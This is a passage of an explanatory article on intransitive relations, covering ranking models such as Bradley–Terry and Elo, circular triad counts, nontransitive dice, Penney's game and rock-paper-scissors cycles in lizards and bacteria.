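# Intransitive relations in nature, voting and games, and what they mean for ranking systems

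## What is an intransitive relation, and what does a ranking assume?

A relation is intransitive if A can stand in it to B, and B to C, without A standing in it to C. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock loses to paper. Biologists have found the same pattern among competing organisms, and political scientists look for it in elections, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also occurs in games and sports. Intransitivity is mainly a problem for rankings, because a chess rating list or a league table places everyone in a single order from best to worst. When results form a cycle, no such order agrees with all of them.

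### Relations, chains and cycles

In mathematics, a relation is a statement about two things, such as "x is faster than y", that is either true or false for each ordered pair. It is transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. LiCalzi's *Sic transit, et non* uses speed as an example: if a cheetah outruns a giraffe and a giraffe outruns a tortoise, we know without a race that the cheetah outruns the tortoise. The relation "beats" is also transitive for poker hands.

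A relation is usually called intransitive if even one chain fails to carry over. Owls eat mice and mice eat grain, but owls don't eat grain, so "eats" is intransitive, even though some chains do carry over (people eat rabbits, rabbits eat carrots, and people eat carrots). A relation is antitransitive if no chain carries over. "Is the mother of" is one example, and "knocked out" in a knockout tournament is another, because if A knocked out B, and B had earlier knocked out C, then A never met C. Some writers reserve the word "intransitive" for this stronger property.

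A cycle is a more specific pattern, a chain in which each item beats the next and the last beats the first. None of the relations in the previous paragraph contains one. Taste gives another example of intransitivity without a cycle. Someone may not notice the difference between 7 and 8 grams of sugar in a coffee, or between 8 and 9, and still prefer 9 grams to 7. "Tastes the same as" is then intransitive, but this person's preferences contain no cycle because they consist of one clear preference and two ties.

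When every pair has a winner, which is the case that matters most for rankings, any failure of transitivity produces a cycle. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Without draws, C must have beaten A, so the three form a cycle called a circular triad. If A and C had drawn, transitivity would still have failed, but there would be no cycle.

### The pairwise table

A pairwise table shows who beats whom, with one row and one column per item. Here is one for five players who have all played one another once. A 1 means that the row player beat the column player.

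| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Each cell determines its mirror image across the diagonal, so ten contests fill the table. When a pair meets more than once, the cell can hold a count of wins, a share of wins, or a margin (one side's wins minus the other's). Seven wins in ten games is a share of 0.70 and a margin of 4. Draws usually count as half a win.

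A perfect ranking is an order of the rows that puts every 1 above the diagonal. In this table, the only exception is that E, in the bottom row, beat B. That result creates a cycle of four, in which B beat C, C beat D, D beat E, and E beat B. No reordering of the rows can remove the cycle.

In a complete table without draws, any cycle of more than three items contains a circular triad. Take B and D, who are not neighbours in the cycle of four. B beat D, so B, D and E form a circular triad. Had D beaten B instead, the triad would have been B, C and D. In a longer cycle, the result between any two items that are not neighbours likewise completes a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three. A complete table without draws therefore fits a single ranking exactly when it contains no circular triad, which is why Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) can treat the triad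 as the basic unit of inconsistency in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*.

A ranking can look correct when you compare only neighbours, even if the results contain cycles. *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) includes an old theorem that every complete table of this kind, however cyclic, allows at least one list in which each item beat the one directly below it. Rédei showed that the number of such lists is always odd. The five players above have five such lists. A comes first in all of them, but C comes second in A-C-D-E-B and last in A-D-E-B-C.

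### Why one number per item rules out cycles

A rating gives each item one number. The relation "larger than" is transitive for numbers, so if A's rating is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's is larger than C's. A system that always predicts a win for the item with the larger rating can therefore never predict a cycle, whatever results the ratings are based on. LiCalzi points out more generally that scoring candidates on a single dimension guarantees transitivity, and therefore a ranking.

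Most rating models go further and predict how often each side wins. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Give A, B and C strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. In terms of odds, A is 2 to 1 against B, B is 2 to 1 against C, and A is 4 to 1 against C. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) states the rule behind this: the odds multiply along a chain.

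Under this rule, if items are arranged in a closed loop and the odds of each against the next are multiplied together, the strengths cancel and the product is always 1: (a/b) × (b/c) × (c/a) = 1. In a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors, where each gesture beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, the product is 8, so the model cannot fit the game with any choice of strengths.

Taking logarithms turns ratios of strengths into differences of ratings, which is the form chess players know. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, puts the rating R at 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, plus a constant. The formula becomes

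P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Predictions depend only on the gap between two ratings, so adding 100 points to everybody's rating changes none of them. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that rates AI-built artifacts on this scale, states that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

If a player rated 2000 faces one rated 1800, the gap is 200 points. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76, and the weaker player's is 0.24. In chess, an expected score is not strictly a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half. The conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same two figures for gaps of 198 to 206 points. The table follows a slightly different curve from the formula, so at a gap of 400 points it gives 0.92 instead of 0.91.

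After the game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). K is a step size, which FIDE sets at 20 for most established players below 2400. If the 1800 player wins, the gain is 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. A draw adds about 5 points and a loss subtracts about 5. Upsets change ratings much more than expected results do, which is how ratings settle.

If a third player is rated 1600, the model gives the 2000 player an expected score of 0.76 against the 1800 player, and the 1800 player the same against the 1600 player. These ratings also fix the 2000 player's expected score against the 1600 player at 0.91, even if the two have never met. Twenty players make 190 pairs, but their ratings supply only 19 independent gaps, so the other 171 expected scores follow from the assumption that rating gaps add up. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh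 and Davidov, 2026) reports that work on paired comparisons almost always makes this assumption and rarely verifies it. Elo's update rule doesn't test it either, so Elo produces a ranking even when the results are cyclic.

### Order when results involve chance

In most contests the better side sometimes loses, so "A beats B" has to mean something like "A beats B at least half the time". That relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least ½, A also beats C with probability at least ½, which is called weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the probability that A beats C to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities. The table below satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one.

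| Chance that row beats column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **B** | 0.30 | – | 0.80 |
| **C** | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |

A is favoured over both B and C, and B is favoured over C, so the order is A, B, C. But A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, and the strong condition requires at least 80. The figures also fail an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires at least the smaller of the other two win rates, 70 per cent.

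Every model that predicts from rating differences satisfies the strong condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains why in terms of distance. If items sit at points on a line, with A above B and B above C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as either step. The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the odds of A against C as the product of the other two odds. From the first two figures, that gives (0.70/0.30) × (0.80/0.20), or about 9.3 to 1, which is a 90 per cent chance. The true figure is 60 per cent. The ranking still has the items in the right order, but someone who bet on A against C using the 90 per cent estimate would lose a lot of money.

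Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that weak stochastic transitivity is the least demanding condition that guarantees an overall order, possibly with ties, so it is all a ranking needs. A rating that is also used to forecast results needs much more. Statisticians also have a practical reason to like the stronger assumptions. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong condition the whole table of probabilities can be estimated with an error that shrinks as items are added, while the moderate and weak conditions are too loose for any meaningful estimate.

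### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count the circular triads in a complete table without inspecting every triple. Any three items either form a circular triad or have one member that beat both of the others. An item with s wins is that member in s(s−1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items it beat. Add this up over all items and the total is the number of consistent triples. The rest are circular:

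circular triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − the sum of s(s−1)/2

where n is the number of items, and the first term is the number of triples.

The five players above had 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, and they form 10 triples. The player with 4 wins accounts for 6 consistent triples, the two with 2 wins for 1 each, and the two with 1 win for none. That makes 8 consistent triples, so the other 2, B-C-E and B-D-E, are circular. Both depend on E's win over B. If B had won that game, the win totals would be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and all 10 triples would be consistent.

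The 2 circular triads out of 10 in the example are close to the average expected by chance. If every contest is the toss of a fair coin, three items have eight equally likely sets of results. Two of the eight are circular, one for each direction round the loop, so on average 25 per cent of triads are circular. For five players, that means 2.5 circular triads.

The number of three-way cycles can also be compared with its maximum, which for an odd number of items n is (n³ − n)/24, or 5 for five players. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the actual number to the maximum. The five players have two cycles, so they score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

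As the number of items grows, the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards 25 per cent, which is also the share that coin tosses produce. A large table with 25 per cent of its triads circular is therefore close to as cyclic as it can be, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether structure or chance produced the cycles. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a population split into three equal groups, rock, paper and scissors, with coin-toss results inside each group. A random triad has one player from each group with probability 2/9, and is then certain to be circular. All three players come from the same group with probability 1/9, and a quarter of those triads are circular. The remaining triads never are. The total is 2/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, the same share as in a crowd of identical players.

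### Cycles that come from noise

As the coin tosses showed, results can form a cycle even when the underlying probabilities do not. This can also happen when the players have a true order. Suppose the better player of any pair wins with probability p. A circular triad occurs if the worst of the three beats the best and the other two games have no upsets, or if the best beats the worst and both other games are upsets. These outcomes have probabilities p²(1−p) and p(1−p)², which add up to p(1−p), the expression Chatterjee and Bhattacharya also derive for this model. The total is 25 per cent at p = 0.5, as with the coin tosses, 21 per cent at 0.7 and 9 per cent at 0.9. So after each pair has played once, a group with a true ranking in which the better player wins 70 per cent of the time looks almost as cyclic as a group with no ranking.

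Playing more games per pair reduces the share of circular triples, but slowly. If the better player wins each game 60 per cent of the time and the majority of games decides each pair, 24 per cent of triples are circular with one game per pair, about 20 per cent with nine, and 2 per cent with about a hundred.

A small table can also look ordered by chance. Five players have ten contests and so 1,024 possible sets of results, of which 120 are perfectly ordered. If coin tosses decided every contest, the results would form a perfect ranking about 12 per cent of the time, and they would contain two or fewer circular triads nearly half the time (480 of the 1,024 cases). The five-player table above is therefore not much evidence of an order, though it is no evidence of a cycle either.

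The position of cycles in the order can help show whether they are real or come from noise. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when items have evenly spaced Bradley–Terry ratings, noise produces circular triads almost only among close neighbours in the true order. The expected number of circular triads then grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of triples grows with its cube, so the circular share shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. But when three small language models in the study compared pairs of homeless households or emergency patients by urgency, the share stayed roughly constant. This is evidence against evenly spaced ratings plus noise, but it does not establish that the cycles are real, because a judge who errs with the same probability p on near and distant pairs would also produce a circular share of p(1−p) at any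 list length.

The usual formal tests assume that the order is transitive and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, objects that failing to find such evidence does not prove transitivity, since there may be too little data. Toyoda's test instead assumes that no consistent order exists until the results rule out intransitivity for every triple of items, so the least clear triple decides the outcome. The simulations in the paper use between 100 and 900 contests per pair. With 15 items, even the smallest of these designs requires 10,500 contests, which is more than most sports will ever supply.

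Singh and Davidov find that the classical triad count is also fairly weak at detecting cycles. Their own tests, which compare the size of each margin with what the best-fitting ratings predict, detect real cycles considerably more often in simulations with a fixed number of items. But they also prove that no such test can detect a cycle if the pairs that actually met form no closed loop, because ratings then fit the results perfectly. A knockout tournament has this kind of schedule. It always produces a champion, even if the entrants beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do, and its results cannot reveal the cycle.

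## How can numbers that are perfectly ordered produce a cycle?

Cycles are impossible when each item has only one number, but possible when items have several. In one example, two players each roll one of three dice, A (2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9), B (1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8) or C (3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7), and the higher number wins. Each die has three equally likely values, so any two dice have nine equally likely pairings.

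| Contest | Pairings that the first die wins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **A against B** | 2–1, 4–1, 9–1, 9–6, 9–8 | 5 of 9 |
| **B against C** | 6–3, 6–5, 8–3, 8–5, 8–7 | 5 of 9 |
| **C against A** | 3–2, 5–2, 5–4, 7–2, 7–4 | 5 of 9 |

Die A beats die B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 56 per cent of the time, although all three dice average 5.

LiCalzi gives the same nine numbers to tennis players in three teams of three. The players are strictly ranked, and the better player always wins. When two teams meet, every player on one team plays every player on the other, and the score is always 5–4. Each team beats one of its rivals and loses to the other, so the teams form a cycle with no best or worst team.

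*Nontransitive dice are unsurprising* (MacIver, 2013) explains where the 5/9 comes from, using a similar set of dice. The numbers fall into a low band (1 to 3), a middle band (4 to 6) and a high band (7 to 9), and each die has one value in each band. In six of the nine pairings the two dice land in different bands, and each die wins three of those, so the three pairings within the same band decide the contest. From best to worst, the order is C, A, B in the low band, B, C, A in the middle band and A, B, C in the high band. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two bands out of three, which brings the winner's total to five of the nine pairings. Three voters with these three orders of preference would produce a majority cycle.

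### Counting wins without their size

Counting how often one die beats another ignores the size of each win. A's five wins over B are by 1, 3, 8, 3 and 1 points, and its four losses are by 4, 6, 2 and 4 points. Both sets add up to 16, so if the loser paid the winner a dollar per point, neither player would have an edge in the long run. Scoring by points can never produce a cycle, because A's average lead over B is the difference between their averages, which means each die is ranked by a single number.

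How often one die beats another depends only on the order of their numbers. If we changed the 9s on die A to 900s, A's average would rise from 5 to 302, but it would still lose to C five times in nine.

The same thing happens when people compare competitors trait by trait. LiCalzi uses a fable about a princess with three suitors, who come out like this:

| | Brawn | Riches | Brains |
|---|---|---|---|
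| **Bob** | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| **Dan** | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| **Ken** | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Bob leads Dan on brawn and brains, Dan leads Ken on brawn and riches, and Ken leads Bob on riches and brains. If the suitor who leads on more traits wins, the three form a cycle. Such a cycle requires at least three traits. With two, leading on most traits means leading on both, and if Bob leads Dan on both and Dan leads Ken on both, Bob also leads Ken on both.

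Using the size of each lead would break the loop, but someone would first have to decide how much muscle a given amount of money is worth. The dice don't have this problem because all their faces use the same scale.

Longer contests can also break a cycle. If the players roll each of the three dice above twice and add the results, B beats A in 44 of the 81 equally likely cases. B beats C by 39 to 38 with 4 ties, and C beats A by the same score, so the order is now B, C, A. But more rolls don't always produce a stable order. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (Easlick, 2026) cites a proof by Buhler, Graham and Hales that for some sets of dice, every possible pattern of winners and losers keeps recurring as the number of rolls grows. The dice in such a set must have equal averages, because otherwise the die with the higher average would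 eventually win almost every time.

### When independent scores cannot form a cycle

Some kinds of random score never produce cycles. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristics Curve* (2023) shows that if the scores have symmetric distributions, the score with the higher midpoint wins more often. A cycle therefore needs at least one lopsided distribution, and of the three dice above, A and B are lopsided. The paper also cites a 1961 theorem by Stanisław Trybuła that rules out cycles among three independent scores whose distributions are identical except for a shift up or down.

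The Bradley–Terry model describes this situation. It is equivalent to assuming that each player's performance on the day is a fixed rating plus random noise, with the same kind of noise for everyone. The theorem does not cover players whose performances vary in different ways, such as a steady player and an erratic one.

The paper mainly concerns medicine. In some clinical trials, researchers compare every treated patient with every patient in the control group, then divide the treated patients' wins by their losses to get a "win ratio". Three treatments can form a cycle on this measure even if all the patients' outcomes fit on a single scale from worst to best.

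### How strong can the cycle be?

The best-known set of such dice has four members. The statistician Bradley Efron invented them in the 1960s:

- A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on the other two
- B has a 3 on every face
- C has a 2 on four faces and a 6 on the other two
- D has a 5 on three faces and a 1 on the other three

A beats B whenever A rolls a 4, which has probability 2/3. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, also with probability 2/3. C beats D whenever C rolls a 6 (1/3), and also when C rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). D beats A whenever D rolls a 5 (1/2), and also when D rolls a 1 and A rolls a 0 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6). Each die therefore beats the next with probability 2/3, and D beats A with the same probability, completing the cycle. The averages don't predict which die wins. A has the lowest average, 2.67, but beats B, which averages 3, and B beats C, which has the highest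 average, 3.33.

Whoever chooses second has the advantage. LiCalzi retells a story in which Warren Buffett offered Bill Gates first pick from a set of four such dice. Gates studied the numbers and told Buffett to choose first.

No set of four independent dice can do better than 2/3 all the way round. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, worked out the largest probability with which every item in a cycle can beat the next when the scores are independent. It is 0.618 for three items, 0.667 for four and 0.732 for ten, and it approaches 3/4 as the cycle gets longer. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the general formula for n items:

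largest probability = 1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n+2)))

For three items, the reasoning is easiest to follow when one die never varies. Suppose C always shows 3. B beats C by rolling above 3, and C beats A when A rolls below 3. Let each of these have probability p. A and B roll independently, so both happen together with probability p², and in that case B beats A. A can therefore beat B at most 1 − p² of the time. If A is also to beat B with probability p, then p cannot be larger than 1 − p², so

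p² + p ≤ 1

and the largest p that satisfies this is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Weighted dice can reach this limit. Suppose A shows 2 with probability 0.618 and otherwise 5, while B shows 4 with probability 0.618 and otherwise 1. A then beats B whenever it rolls a 5 (0.382), and also when it rolls a 2 and B rolls a 1 (0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236), for a total of 0.618. Letting C vary too doesn't raise the limit. Trybuła proved that in any cycle of three independent scores, the smallest of the three winning probabilities plus the product of the other two is at most 1.

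Rooney (2025) proves in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* that dice with equally likely faces can have any fraction above 1/2, up to the limit, as their winning probability in a cycle of any length. The advantage can therefore be very small. Easlick constructs a cycle of three ten-sided dice, with face values between 1 and 10, in which each die beats the next in 51 of 100 pairings. You would need to roll each pair roughly 10,000 times to be reasonably sure that a 51 per cent win rate was not luck.

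Trybuła's condition implies that when contests are decided by comparing independent scores, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least 71 per cent of the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand's figures imply that if you pick three winning probabilities at random between 1/2 and 1, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that independent scores can produce a cycle with those probabilities.

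Stronger cycles need another explanation. Usiskin shows that if the scores may depend on one another, the limit on how often each of n items can beat the next rises to (n − 1)/n, which is only 2/3 for three items. In rock-paper-scissors, each gesture beats the next every time. No set of scores, fixed or random, can reproduce that, because the outcome depends on how the two gestures interact. So if three fighters each beat the next 80 per cent of the time, something about each pairing must affect the result, because three performances on one scale can't produce that cycle, however erratic they are.

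### Penney's game

A single fair coin can also produce a cycle. In a game that Walter Penney published in 1969, two players each choose a sequence of three heads or tails. They then toss a coin until one of the sequences appears, and the player who chose it wins. Khovanova and Li (2020), in *The Penney's Game with Group Action*, give a cycle of four sequences:

- THH beats HHT, at odds of 3 to 1
- HHT beats HTT, at 2 to 1
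- HTT beats TTH, at 3 to 1
- TTH beats THH, at 2 to 1

The odds are 3 to 1 in favour of THH over HHT. If the first two tosses are both heads, which has probability 1/4, HHT is certain to win, because the run of heads must end sometime and the first tail completes HHT. Otherwise THH is certain to win, because the first two heads in a row will come just after a tail.

HHT and HTT both start with a head, so the contest between them begins at the first head. If the next toss is also a head, HHT is certain to win. If the next two tosses are both tails, HTT wins. If they are a tail and then a head, the players are back where they were after the first head. HHT's chance of winning, p, therefore satisfies p = 1/2 + p/4, which gives p = 2/3. Swapping heads and tails turns these two results into the other two.

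All four sequences take eight tosses to appear on average. Khovanova and Li's formulas imply that their waiting times also have the same distribution, so if each player tossed a separate coin, no sequence would have an edge over any other. The cycle exists only because the players share a coin, which means that the end of one sequence can be the beginning of another. THH ends in HH, and HHT begins with HH. Unless the game opens with two heads, the first HH follows a tail, so THH wins while HHT still needs one more toss.

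The second player can also use this to choose a reply, which is the opposite of the first player's middle toss followed by the first player's first two tosses. The reply to HTT, for example, is HHT. LiCalzi notes that for sequences of three, this rule wins at least two times in three.

The mathematician John Conway found a way to calculate the odds for any two sequences X and Y from their overlaps. Compare the last k tosses of X with the first k tosses of Y, for every length k. Whenever they match, add 2 to the power k − 1, and call the total XY. The odds that Y appears before X are

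(XX − XY) to (YY − YX)

If X is HHT and Y is THH, then XX = 4, XY = 1, YY = 4 and YX = 3, so the odds are again 3 to 1. Conway gave no proof, but *Penney's Game Odds From No-Arbitrage* (2019) derives the odds by combining fair bets on single tosses into a fair bet on a sequence.

With sequences of four coin tosses, the one that takes longer to appear on average can still be more likely to appear first. In an example from Khovanova and Li, HTHT takes 20 tosses on average and THTT takes 18, yet HTHT comes first 9 times in 14. Like A in Efron's set, HTHT is worse on average but wins more often, because the result doesn't depend on how much longer the loser would have taken.

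### Are such dice rare?

Dice like these are more common than people often assume when they first see them. In *Intransitive Dice*, Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013) listed every six-sided die with faces from 1 to 6 that add up to 21, as on an ordinary die. These 32 dice form 4,960 sets of three, of which 2,333 contain no ties. Of those 2,333 sets, 577 (24.7 per cent) are cycles, almost exactly the one quarter expected if coin tosses decided which die beat which. The researchers conjectured that the share approaches one quarter as the number of sides grows.

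*The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022), by Polymath, an open online collaboration of mathematicians, proved this for a slightly different way of choosing dice. For dice with many sides, knowing that A beats B and B beats C barely helps to predict whether A beats C. The proof's central step shows that almost every die beats about half of the others. Since the dice have nearly equal numbers of wins, the formula for circular triads implies that about a quarter of all triples are circular.

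Polymath's version gives equal weight to every ordered list of faces. The faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 can appear in 720 orders and 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 in 20, so the first die is 36 times as likely to be chosen. In the original version, from Conrey and colleagues, both dice are equally likely. Sah and Sawhney (2023) proved the conjecture for that version too, in *The intransitive dice kernel*.

Conrey and colleagues also expected larger sets to behave like coin tosses, but they do not. In Polymath's experiments, four random dice had a perfect order about 39 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent for coin tosses. Cornacchia and Hązła (2020) proved in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* that the difference is real for dice with continuous faces, and Sah and Sawhney extended the result to both whole-number versions. Cycles through all four dice are also slightly more common than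 they would be with coin tosses. A four-cycle contains two circular triads and a perfect order contains none, so the two must be equally common to keep the overall share of triads that are circular at one quarter.

The one-quarter result depends heavily on how the dice are chosen. Conrey and colleagues simulated several methods:

| Rule for choosing the faces | Sides | Share of triples that are cycles |
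|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to n, fixed total | 50 | 24% |
| Random decimals, rescaled to a fixed total | 30 | 17% (ties excluded) |
| Any positive whole numbers, fixed total | 20 | 1.3% |
| Whole numbers from 1 to n, any total | 50 | 0.3% |

In the last row the totals differ, and the die with the higher total almost always wins, so the dice have a near-perfect ranking. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) proves that the probability of a cycle also approaches zero as the number of sides grows, if all faces are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which can be any continuous distribution.

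*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hązła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that cycles become vanishingly rare, even among dice with equal totals, if the faces follow a bell curve or almost any other continuous distribution that isn't flat. A face's percentile is the share of all possible faces that are lower, and when the dice have many sides, the one with the higher total of percentiles nearly always wins. This total works like a rating, so it can't produce a cycle. With a bell curve, dice with equal face totals still have different percentile totals, which rank them. With a flat distribution, a face's percentile rises in exact proportion to its value, so dice with equal face totals also have equal percentile totals, and whatever else decides the contest produces cycles as often as possible.

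Cycles are common among random dice only when the dice are almost exactly matched on the one number that would otherwise rank them. If players behave the same way, real cycles should be easiest to find among opponents of nearly equal strength, but chance upsets also produce the most false cycles among those opponents.

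## Which living things have been shown to compete in a rock-paper-scissors cycle?

Biologists have good evidence of rock-paper-scissors cycles in only a few living things. The best-known cases are a small lizard from western North America and strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Ecologists have also reported cycles, with weaker evidence, among animals that encrust coral reefs. In the lizards and the bacteria, each type has a tactic or weapon that works against one rival and fails against the other, so their cycles can be much stronger than a cycle of three dice.

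When biologists say that one type of organism beats another, they usually mean that it leaves more offspring when the two live together, even if they never fight. Its share of the population therefore grows.

### Side-blotched lizards

The side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, weighs 3 to 10 grams and matures in a year. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of finding mates:

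- Orange males are very aggressive and hold large territories with many females.
- Blue males are less aggressive, hold smaller territories and guard their females.
- Yellow males hold no territory. They look like receptive females and sneak into other males' territories to mate.

Orange males can dominate blue males and take females from them. Yellow males outcompete orange males because sneaking works well in an orange male's large territory, but it works badly against blue males, who stay close to their mates. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

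Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described this cycle in a 1996 paper, which Hilbe (2025) reproduces for students in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*. From 1990 to 1995 they studied the lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California, which had between 62 and 127 males in each of the last five years. They marked the adults, mapped their home ranges from daily counts, and credited each male with the females who lived only on his range, plus a share of those whose ranges overlapped with several males. They then estimated how much each neighbour of a given colour added to or subtracted from a male's total.

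| Contest | Estimated effect of one neighbour |
|---|---|
| **Orange against blue** | An orange male gained sole access to 1.10 females per blue neighbour; a blue male lost sole access to 0.11 per orange neighbour |
| **Yellow against orange** | A yellow male gained sole access to 0.23 females and a share of 0.54 more per orange neighbour; an orange male lost a share of 0.55 per yellow neighbour |
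| **Blue against yellow** | A blue male gained a share of 0.25 females per yellow neighbour |

All these effects were statistically significant, but they come from different years. The two figures for orange against blue, for example, are from 1993 and 1992. The 1.10 figure probably rests on a handful of cases, because orange males that year averaged only 0.09 blue neighbours each. The lizards also chose their own neighbours, so differences between territories, such as food or cover, could explain part of the pattern.

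The numbers of each colour changed in the order that the cycle predicts. Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992 and yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue males were common again. One turn of the cycle is not much evidence on its own, because the population would have followed this order one time in eight if each colour had given way to either of the other two at random. The case is convincing mainly because the neighbour effects agree with the yearly changes.

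Sinervo later found a very similar system in the European common lizard. His university, UC Santa Cruz, described it as a cycle in which force beats cooperation, cooperation beats deception, and deception beats force. White-bellied males fill the role of the blue ones and cooperate with one another to keep yellow males away.

### How many kinds of male are there?

For decades, biologists modelled the side-blotched lizard's colours as caused by three variants of one gene, one for each colour. Corl, Guzman and colleagues found only two variants (*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, 2026).

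They first compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males from one population. Only one stretch of DNA, next to a gene called SPR, differed consistently between the colours. SPR helps make an orange pigment as well as several hormones and brain chemicals, so it could link a male's colour to his behaviour. The stretch comes in two versions, O and B, and each male inherits two copies. They then checked which versions 20 yellow males carried.

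| Throat colour | Two B copies | One of each | Two O copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orange** | 0 | 0 | 44 |
| **Blue** | 9 | 33 | 3 |
| **Yellow** | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Every orange male had two copies of O, while one copy of B was normally enough to make a male blue. Three males recorded as blue had no copy of B, but field workers may have recorded their color incorrectly, since every blue male with a photograph on file carried B.

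Yellow males had no version of their own, and 16 of the 20 carried B. The other four were unusually small, so their yellow throats may have been a passing stage of growth. Most yellow males in the wild have a light-blue patch at the base of the throat, and all ten such males in the sample carried B. Allowing for this, Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91 per cent of yellow males are genetically similar to blue ones.

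They propose that a male with a B copy becomes blue if he wins a territory, and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks. Biologists call this plasticity, meaning that the same genes can produce different bodies or behaviour in different circumstances. Earlier researchers had seen some yellow males turn blue late in the breeding season, typically when a territory fell vacant. The idea also fits fourteen years of field surveys, in which blue and yellow males tended to be common in the same years and scarce when orange males were common. If the colours came from three separate variants, an increase in any one should have made both others less common.

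The evidence against a third variant at SPR is strong, but the evidence for plasticity is less direct. A search of the rest of the genome found no gene for yellow throats, but it included only 20 yellow males and could have missed a gene with a modest effect. The 1996 paper also estimated that inheritance explained 96 per cent of the variation in throat colour, which is hard to reconcile with males turning yellow because they lack a territory. Giving territories to some young B males and denying them to others would be a more direct test.

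If Corl and colleagues are right, the three mating strategies still form a cycle, but the gene versions do not, because there are only two and a cycle needs at least three. Whether B becomes more common relative to O depends on what proportion of B carriers sneak rather than guard. In the researchers' simulations, orange males took over when too few B carriers sneaked. Individual males can also change strategy, and a yellow male who turns blue moves from the losing side to the winning side of the contest between yellow and blue. A pairwise table for these lizards therefore has to list strategies, not genes or individual males.

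The new two-variant model also fits the timing better. The wild population cycles about every five years, and one version of the model took six generations per cycle, compared with 44 for the three-variant model. The two-variant model was also usually better at keeping all the colours. In simulated populations of 100, the three-variant model lost at least one variant within 1,000 generations in 91 per cent of runs, while the two-variant model did so in 3 per cent when 40 per cent of B carriers became yellow.

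Plasticity may also explain how such a game could start. If each of the three strategies needs its own gene variant, two mutations have to arise one after the other. But a population with only two strategies is unstable, because paper would replace rock before scissors arose. If one gene variant can produce two strategies, a single mutation is enough to give the population all three. Corl and colleagues describe known examples in other species as rare, but suspect that many more involve plasticity of this kind.

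### Bacteria that poison one another

Some strains of *E. coli* make toxins called colicins, which kill other *E. coli*. The genes for a colicin sit on a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, along with a gene that makes the cell immune to its own toxin. A cell has to burst to release the colicin, and only a small fraction of cells do so. Three kinds of strain can form a cycle:

- The toxin-producing strain kills the sensitive strain.
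- The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain. Resistance comes from changes to the proteins that let colicin into the cell, and the cell also needs those proteins to take up nutrients.
- The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-producing strain, because the toxin doesn't harm it and it doesn't bear the cost of the plasmid.

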